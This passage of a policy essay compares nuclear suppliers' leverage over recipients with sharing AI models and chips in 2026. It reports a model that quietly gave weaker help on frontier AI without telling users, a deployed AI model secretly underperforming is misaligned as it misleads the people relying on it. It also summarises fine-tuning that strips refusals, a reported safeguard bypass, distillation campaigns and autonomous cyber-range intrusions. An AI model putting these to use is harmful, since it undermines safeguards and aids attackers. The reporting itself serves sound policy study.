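| Yearly chance of starting one, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries that got the bomb, of those that pursued it from 1954 on | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
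| US intelligence assessments that overestimated a weapons programme | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing the bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries with nuclear power look slightly less likely to start a weapons programme if only operating reactors count. But their yearly chance of starting one is two and a half times that of countries without nuclear power if reactors under construction count too. The p-value for that difference is 0.10, so if nuclear power made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

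These percentages are based on very few cases. The 0.17 per cent is one case in 592 country-years, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. The 0.51 per cent is four cases in 780 country-years. The whole dataset, which runs from 1954 to 2000, contains about fifteen starts in nearly 6,200 country-years.

One doubtful case, Iran, can therefore change the result. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but had suspended the work by the time it started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. In the simplest version of Miller's model, nuclear power has a marginally significant link to weapons programmes (p = 0.09). Without Iran, the link is no longer close to significant (p = 0.26).

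Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which would help them build a bomb anyway. After Miller controlled for economic and industrial capacity, the odds ratio for nuclear power fell to 1.4, meaning that countries with it had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. He could not distinguish that from no effect. The odds ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24. Miller ran nine models, using three measures of nuclear power and three sets of controls. In seven, countries with nuclear power had slightly lower odds of starting a programme, but none of the nine gave a significant result for nuclear power.

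Miller concedes that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases. He argues that a strong effect should still produce a large positive estimate, even if an imprecise one, and most of his estimates are small and negative. This is a good argument against the view that nuclear power is a main cause of proliferation, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Fifteen cases are too few to establish or rule out a 40 per cent increase in the odds, which a supplier would want to know about.

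The comparison of countries that got the bomb is even more fragile. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa succeeded with nuclear energy programmes, and China, Israel and North Korea without them. But an international consortium was briefly building a power reactor in North Korea before the country's first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme for that reason, the success rates become 50 per cent with nuclear power and 28.5 per cent without. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes mostly show no advantage for countries with nuclear power.

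Miller's evidence on detection comes from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing the bomb. Analysts underestimated programmes much less often when the country had nuclear power, but overestimated them much more often. After subtracting both kinds of error, 37 per cent of assessments were correct for countries with nuclear power and 33 per cent for the rest. So an open nuclear power programme made analysts more alarmed but hardly more accurate. Overestimating is the better mistake for preventing proliferation, because it brings pressure early. It may harm an honest recipient, but these data cannot show how much, because every country in them was seeking a weapon. Governments also choose which assessments to declassify, and may keep their worst failures secret.

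Countries that pursued the bomb alongside nuclear power were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year. The difference remains after Miller adjusts for whether the country was an ally or an adversary and for the tougher sanctions laws of the late 1970s. He accepts that American sanctions on their own have seldom forced a country to end a weapons programme, though he thinks they delay it. If the countries with most to lose gave in to the threat of sanctions, a count of the sanctions imposed would leave out their main effect.

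### Threats that worked and threats nobody made

Taiwan and South Korea both gave in to American pressure. Each had begun a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a nuclear power programme that relied on American supplies. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was counting on reactors to lower that share. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over its nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

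South Korea's first nuclear plant also depended on American equipment and fuel, and the 1973 oil crisis had made imported energy far more expensive. Canada also applied pressure, threatening to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up its planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Besides the pressure over nuclear fuel, the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection from both countries and cut foreign aid. Miller says these threats played a key role, so the two cases can't show what a fuel cutoff would have achieved alone. He calls them, along with Japan and Sweden, easy cases for his argument because all four countries were allies or friends of the United States.

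Sweden shows more clearly how dependence develops, because its government had planned to use its power reactors to produce plutonium for a bomb. But Sweden's early reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense. Those needed enriched uranium from the United States, which came with inspections. The United States kept the price of this uranium low in this period to encourage countries to choose light-water reactors. Sweden dropped the weapons plan for several reasons, but by then it could not have carried the plan out without crippling its power programme.

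Dependence can also create a lobby for restraint inside the recipient country. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing Japanese nuclear weapons, because the discussion might have disrupted their plans to reprocess spent fuel.

The four countries that built bombs alongside nuclear power were also exposed to outside pressure, but suppliers applied it weakly or late. France tested a bomb in 1960, before the United States had a firm non-proliferation policy, and never faced a threat of US sanctions. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed apartheid would keep the sanctions in place whatever they did about the bomb, so they saw little to gain by stopping. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them to pursue other goals. Dalton (2026) recounts in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation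 and its Discontents* that the United States overlooked Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s to secure help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

### What inspectors could see

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections but still nearly built a bomb. The standard safeguards of the 1980s covered only places where a country had nuclear material, and inspectors relied on the country to declare those places. They could confirm that declared uranium was still where it should be, but they had few means of finding a plant that Iraq had not declared.

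After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment and kept most of the work secret. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on buying a large reactor from abroad. It was watching for an open programme with foreign reactors, not secret enrichment. By Miller's account, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War of 1991 and outsiders dismantled the programme. The war had other causes, so outsiders stopped Iraq in time largely by luck.

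North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. American intelligence had spotted one of them in 1982, two years into construction, but took another two years to realise that its size suited it to making plutonium. Washington was not convinced that North Korea wanted a bomb until 1989. The IAEA's inspectors analysed the programme well once they could examine it, but they concluded that it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

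The United States then tried a new bargain, the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for light-water power reactors, which would have left it dependent on imported fuel. An American-led consortium did not start building the reactors until 2002 and stopped the following year. No reactor ever ran, so North Korea never came to depend on fuel that others could cut off. The freeze also covered only plutonium, and Pakistan had been helping North Korea enrich uranium since 1997. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

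After the failures in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA and its members agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. As the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) explains, it lets inspectors visit uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research sites that hold no nuclear material. They can arrive at short notice and take environmental samples over wide areas, and they can ask to see undeclared sites when a country's account is inconsistent. The protocol is voluntary, but 144 countries have ratified it. It might well have exposed Iraq's programme earlier, though hidden centrifuge plants are still hard to find.

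Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear power programmes, enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards and, on Way's reading, an interest in the bomb. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's facilities, alongside the IAEA. The inspectors have a strong reason to be thorough, since a secret weapons programme next door would threaten their own country first.

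It is less clear that mutual inspection caused the restraint. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries by 1985, and relations between the two had been improving for several years before inspections began. Inspection probably confirmed a decision each government had already taken, and made it harder for a later government to reverse that decision in secret. Neither country has adopted the Additional Protocol, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts a regional arrangement like theirs as an interim substitute when its members consider selling enrichment or reprocessing technology.

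### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA can no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and applied the Additional Protocol, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran suspended the Additional Protocol in 2021.

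On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. According to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

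The most worrying gap concerns uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. The IAEA's last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on the day the bombing began. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can no longer determine how much there is or where it is.

*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that the attacks, not Iran, are to blame for the disruption to inspections. His government has an obvious interest in saying so, but a country that expects its enemies to bomb the sites it declares does have a reason to stop declaring them. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended the inspections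 through which outsiders had known how much uranium Iran had.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors worked only at the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, so Miller's theory would predict that Iran has more to lose by closing it to inspectors than by closing other sites. But Bushehr also escaped damage in the strikes, which may be the simpler explanation.

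### The Saudi agreement

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on looser terms than Washington usually demands. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that it would take effect in December. The strictest American terms, known as the "gold standard", require a customer to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to adopt the Additional Protocol, but the Saudi agreement requires neither step.

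Only 2 of the 26 American nuclear agreements in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet the gold standard (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The missing Additional Protocol sets the Saudi agreement apart. Among America's other partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack one, and they inspect each other.

Saudi Arabia will instead accept extra inspections under a separate agreement with the United States. These inspections cover only sites where the two countries work together, which IAEA inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. The Arms Control Association reads the agreement as not letting inspectors demand access to undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. That would leave the same gap that Iraq used in the 1980s. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has threatened to build a bomb if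 Iran does.

The agreement also opens a path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The two governments will spend two years studying whether it makes sense there. If they agree to go ahead with American technology, enrichment will be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, or 20 per cent after a further study. The United States might build and run the plant itself, to keep Saudi staff away from the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another supplier.

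Supporters of the agreement say the alternative was to leave the Saudi market to China or Russia, which have asked for fewer assurances. Miller's research partly supports this argument. In 2017 he advised the United States not to insist on the gold standard, because customers could go elsewhere and Washington would lose its influence over them. A Saudi power programme that ran on American reactors and fuel for thirty years would give the United States considerable leverage. An enrichment plant on Saudi soil would remove much of that leverage, because Saudi Arabia could then make its own fuel.

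President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. If Washington uses its leverage to win recognition of Israel, it may have less left to win stricter inspections. The terms may also spread, because the United Arab Emirates can ask to revise its own agreement if a neighbour gets a better one.

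### A weaker supplier

The United States dominated the nuclear trade when its threats swayed Taiwan and South Korea. By 2017 American companies had won export orders for only 4 of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Russia had become the leading exporter, and China hoped to become a major one. Russia has usually taken back the spent fuel from reactors it supplies, which reduces the danger from plutonium. China has a worse record, including giving Pakistan enriched uranium in the 1980s, although it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and became more careful.

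Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, does not think the decline of the American nuclear industry will be decisive, because safeguards have become stricter worldwide and the United States can threaten to withdraw other things, such as military protection or access to trade and finance. He worries more that sanctions are losing their force, because target countries have learned to protect their economies and no longer trust Washington to keep a deal. He thought Iran might try to build a bomb if it expected the United States and Israel to lack the will or capacity for war. Both countries attacked Iran the following year, which suggests that military force has replaced some of the leverage sanctions once provided, though the inspections were lost as a result.

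Leverage also works only if the supplier is willing to use it. Dalton reports that Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine are now debating nuclear weapons to some degree, and that some people in Washington would welcome a few more friendly nuclear-armed states. If an ally did start a weapons programme, the United States would have to choose between tolerating it and imposing the sanctions that American law requires. Menton notes that Washington is already open to enrichment and reprocessing by South Korea, though it pressed the country to give up a reprocessing plant in the 1970s.

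### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann found that peaceful nuclear aid raised the risk of weapons programmes, and Brown and Kaplow found the same for help from the IAEA, but Miller found no clear effect of nuclear power. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements of many kinds, including those on research reactors and training, whereas Miller counted power reactors in operation or under construction. Agreements on nuclear power alone were also associated with a higher chance of pursuing the bomb in Fuhrmann's study, but many of them never led to a reactor.

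Miller names 24 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but did not begin to build a power reactor between 1945 and 2003, the years that Fuhrmann's data cover. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued the bomb at some point, according to Way. Fuhrmann counts such countries as recipients of peaceful help, while Miller counts them as countries without nuclear power. So if the agreement came before the weapons programme, that programme makes peaceful help look more dangerous in Fuhrmann's study and nuclear power look safer in Miller's.

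Both results could be correct. A country that has received training and a research reactor has learned something useful for a weapon, but it would lose little if its suppliers left. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported reactor fuel has learned more, but it would also lose far more. Miller himself offers this explanation, noting that ending a cooperation agreement harms a country much less than crippling its power supply. If he is right, the most dangerous recipient is a country that has learned from foreign help but does not yet depend on it.

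There are too few cases to test that idea properly. Miller's main dataset records the start of about fifteen weapons programmes, and Kroenig's result on sensitive assistance depends on three countries. Researchers have nevertheless reported more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation, according to a review that Miller cites. With so few events, some of those findings are bound to be due to chance, and how a researcher classifies Iran or North Korea can matter as much as the choice of theory.

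Miller leaves NPT membership out of his main models because nuclear power may affect whether a country joins the treaty, and controlling for membership could hide part of the effect he wants to measure. When he adds it as a check, his results barely change. This suggests that membership does not explain his finding, but it does not show whether the same aid is safer when the recipient is a member. Kroenig found that members were less likely to get the bomb, but Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all worked towards weapons while they belonged to the treaty.

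Finally, suppliers choose whom to help, and their choices can bias the results in either direction. They tend to help countries with dangerous enemies, which makes help look more dangerous than it is. When they refuse power reactors to governments they distrust, nuclear power looks safer than it is. Miller found attempts to block reactors in Libya and Iran, and only the one in Libya succeeded, so he doubts that refusals explain his result. He cannot rule out that recipients also select themselves, because governments that do not want a bomb may be more willing to rely on foreign fuel. The same may have happened in Kroenig's data on reactors.

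## Sharing access to models

If Miller is right about nuclear power, a supplier should worry most about a recipient that has learned what it wanted and no longer needs help. With AI models, whether a recipient still needs the supplier depends mainly on who holds the weights. A government with hosted access relies on the supplier for every answer, but if it has its own copy of the weights, it can run the model without the supplier.

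### Four levels of access

A supplier can choose among several arrangements, from a public chatbot to a full copy of the model.

| Level | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can see | What the recipient keeps when access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use with filters | Ask questions and run tasks, except those the filters block | Requests, answers and account details | The answers, including any code, and what its staff learned |
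| Hosted use with fewer filters, for vetted users | The same, plus some risky work such as hunting for security flaws | The same, plus the identity of each vetted user | The same, possibly including attack tools and lists of unfixed flaws |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Retrain a private version of the model on its own examples and use it | The training examples, as well as requests and answers | The examples and the answers, but not the retrained model |
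| A copy of the weights | Run, retrain and copy the model, and remove its safety training | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees to report | Everything |

How much a supplier can see of its model's use depends on whether it keeps logs, which a government may refuse to allow. A defence ministry that asks a foreign company's model about the ministry's own networks shows the company where those networks are weak. The ministry will want a promise that nobody stores its requests, but keeping that promise would remove the supplier's best way of noticing misuse.

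Filters back up a model's own training to refuse by scanning requests and answers and blocking forbidden subjects, such as how to make a pathogen. A supplier can tighten its restrictions at any time, and the recipient may not notice. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic faced an outcry after the documentation for its new model, Claude Fable 5, disclosed that the model would give weaker help with building frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) recorded on his blog. A supplier could easily use hidden limits to hold something back from a country it only partly trusts. But a government that suspects a hidden limit will doubt that it is getting what it was promised, so a bargain would probably need to let recipients test the model they receive.

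Security work is the usual reason for loosening the filters. A tester often proves that a flaw is dangerous by exploiting it, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks the tester. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for security work, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability*. Vetting can establish who a user is today but, as with customers for reactors, not what the user will want after a war or a change of government.

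Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A health ministry could use it to teach a model local languages and treatment rules. Fine-tuning can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the examples look harmless. If the supplier hosts the fine-tuning, it can read the examples first, test the new version before anyone uses it, and delete that version later.

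A supplier that hands over the weights can do none of this. It cannot repair a fault that researchers discover afterwards, and it has to rely on the recipient to keep thieves out. Each extra holder gives thieves another place to try, and they need only one to be careless. (A supplier that runs its model in a data centre on the recipient's soil is still offering hosted use, but the local government could seize the machines.)

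O'Keefe wanted the benefits of his scheme to be worth little to a member that quits. Hosted access comes closer to this than anything else a supplier could offer, but a member that quits still keeps whatever it produced with the model, and it may have used the model's answers to train its own model.

### What a recipient could do with a current model

Suppose a friendly government gets a model with few filters to check the software its ministries use, and the model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on computers all over the world. The government could tell the program's maker, which would make everyone safer, or it could tell only its spies, who could use the flaw in attacks even after the government loses access to the model. The model's supplier couldn't tell from its log which the government had done.

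American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have already tested Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, for both cyber defence and digital espionage, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of the best public evidence of what such access is now worth comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives results from a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find, but this time it planted none.

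Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave it the goal of taking administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division, and no other guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The successful models ran experiments on the network's defences and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber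 capability.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. An error in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

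The results could also be underestimates, because AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve a model's performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a supplier would most want to know when considering sharing them with a government that has its own skilled hackers.

Another evaluator, Irregular, did find a limit in its tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the hardest category. On the hard challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

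AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results are closer to how the models would perform for a vetted user with very few filters, or for a country that had obtained the weights and removed the safeguards.

A supplier hosting the model would have had some chance of noticing an attack like this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted most of a waking day and used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and a supplier that kept logs would have had a record of all of them. The supplier would have seen none of this activity if the attacker had run its own copy of the weights.

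The results also support the idea of giving allies a model a generation behind the best, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. But that protection is temporary. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI had reported that only in April. Models that anyone can download are also catching up. AISI has found that they now lag in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025.

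### Training another model on the answers

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, so the weaker model can keep some of the stronger one's abilities after access to it ends. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper was one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne.

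Distillation passes on selected skills rather than making the student a full copy of the teacher, and the developer still needs a reasonable model to start from and the chips to train it. Adding skills this way is cheap because the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. Distillation is also legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

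The supplier's filters run on the supplier's computers, so the student does not acquire them through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against, for example, helping to make biological weapons. This is probably right about the filters, but the student's refusals depend on how its developer trains it, and a careful developer could add its own protections.

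American companies made their most detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills it sought |
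|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

That comes to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts and traced some of the use to individual researchers. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

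A supplier of hosted access can therefore learn a lot about who is copying its model, but Anthropic learned much of this only after its model had given millions of answers. Anthropic did not sell access in China, so the companies it accused had never been legitimate customers. When TechInformed reported the accusations, it said none of the three companies had responded publicly.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said the government would help companies detect it and look for ways to punish those responsible (Newsday). A House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions. The State Department also reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the Chinese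 companies.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions and treats the president's freedom to withhold them as leverage. It also says that American companies shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to tell one another. A user banned by one company can then move to another that has not been warned.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official quoted in the Reuters story, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

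On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms they named included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agencies named six firms in total, and that Anthropic had separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs.

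China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) report these remarks in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

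Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had not put the accused companies on its main trade blacklist. Anthropic had meanwhile tightened restrictions on its own service. According to the company's own figures, which Zhou cites, the new measures cut the usable reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. One restriction on its newest models applies to every customer who connects software to Claude, whether or not Anthropic suspects them of anything.

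It is still unclear how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. American companies have a commercial interest in the first explanation, as Chinese companies do in the second. Even Just Security, which has called for tougher action, said the public record did not show how much any particular lab relied on distillation.

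The crackdown may eventually provide some evidence of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. If their progress slows once American companies restrict what outsiders can extract, distillation probably mattered a lot. But the United States tightened its chip rules at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two measures. Both The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describe them as a joint threat to Chinese developers.

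Companies that had no permission to use Claude have been accused of distilling it. If outsiders distil a model anyway, giving an honest recipient hosted access may add little to the spread. But a whole country's legitimate use would also make distillers harder to detect. The supplier's main advantage over the present situation is that it would know which government to complain to and could withdraw that government's access. The deal could naturally include a promise not to distil, or to stop domestic companies from doing so.

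### Who could use frontier models in 2026

Governments and companies made several decisions during 2026 about who could use the most capable models. They did not present these decisions as bargains, but they show how a supplier behaves when access is valuable and it has to choose who gets it.

In the spring, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Its programme, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI soon found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable at cyberattacks. A supplier that wants safety commitments in exchange for a restricted model may therefore have only a short time before a competitor can offer an equivalent.

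European governments wanted Mythos too. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, and EU institutions openly demanded access. By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, Stanciuc reported that the US government was deciding which allies could use the most capable cyber models, and that it had alternated between blocking foreign access and widening it through Project Glasswing.

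The US government had shown its power over access on Friday, 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or the newer Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, so it did. Its other models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

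The order followed a report that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that it is unclear whether anyone independent checked the researchers' claim. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser says some would call the order retaliation, but he does not rely on that theory because he thinks even a sound technical case should go through a fair process.

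Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later. In a second letter, he allowed a list of "trusted partners", mainly large American companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees could use it too. The reason he gave was that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

The government's legal authority to control foreign access to hosted models is unsettled. Export controls apply to things that leave the country or pass to foreigners, but a hosted model stays on its servers and foreign users receive only its answers. The Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when it replies to a foreign user's prompt. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. If the courts agree, Washington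 would need a new law or the companies' cooperation before it could credibly promise hosted access to an ally or threaten to withdraw it. A bargain over weights or chips would have a firmer legal basis.

The American government also restricted testing by its closest ally, asking OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the government had reversed that decision, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Trump administration and the two companies did not immediately comment, but AISI's next results fit the report, because it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it.

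None of these accounts mentions a foreign government making a safety commitment in return for access. There are no reports that Britain had to change its laws, or that Washington asked European countries to regulate frontier AI or accept inspectors before their organisations could use Mythos. The closest thing to a condition was Lutnick's reference to safeguards, but that concerned use of the model itself. In a bargain, the recipient would have to make a broader commitment, such as controlling the AI its own companies develop.

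The events of 2026 show that a supplier can cut off hosted access quickly and restore it selectively, though this may affect allies' trust. They don't show whether offering access can persuade recipients to exercise restraint, because nobody tried to make that exchange. Britain's case reverses the usual roles of the nuclear bargain, because the recipient uses its access to check the supplier's product, and the supplier gets expert testing in return.

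Rasser proposes that an American agency review the security of frontier models, and that allied countries eventually recognise one another's reviews. He wants this mainly to prevent another sudden shutdown. The United States could also use the arrangement to start a bargain, by requiring an ally to run its own competent review system before the ally's government and companies receive models that the public cannot use.

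## Sharing chips and computing power

A supplier that wants to follow the nuclear example more closely can offer compute instead of models. Advanced AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield found that even fewer firms make them than make sensitive nuclear equipment. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, which nobody can do with copies of a model.

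Inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting fuel rods, because chips are general-purpose. The same chips can recommend videos one week and train a model to find security flaws the next. What the chips produce is also easy to copy. A government has to make more plutonium for each additional bomb, but once it has trained a model, it can send copies of the weights anywhere. An inspector would still find all the chips in place.

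Chip suppliers have an advantage over nuclear suppliers because AI chips go out of date, while the plutonium that India's CIRUS reactor made in the 1960s would still be usable today. A five-year-old chip still runs, but it needs far more electricity than a new one to do the same work, so a recipient that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying.

### Who holds the machines

A supplier can sell chips, run its own data centre in the recipient's country, or rent out machines at home over the internet.

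| | Selling chips | Running a data centre abroad | Renting out machines at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machines | The recipient | The supplier, on the recipient's soil | The supplier |
| What the supplier can see | Where it delivered the chips, and little afterwards | Who its customers are and how much compute they use | The same |
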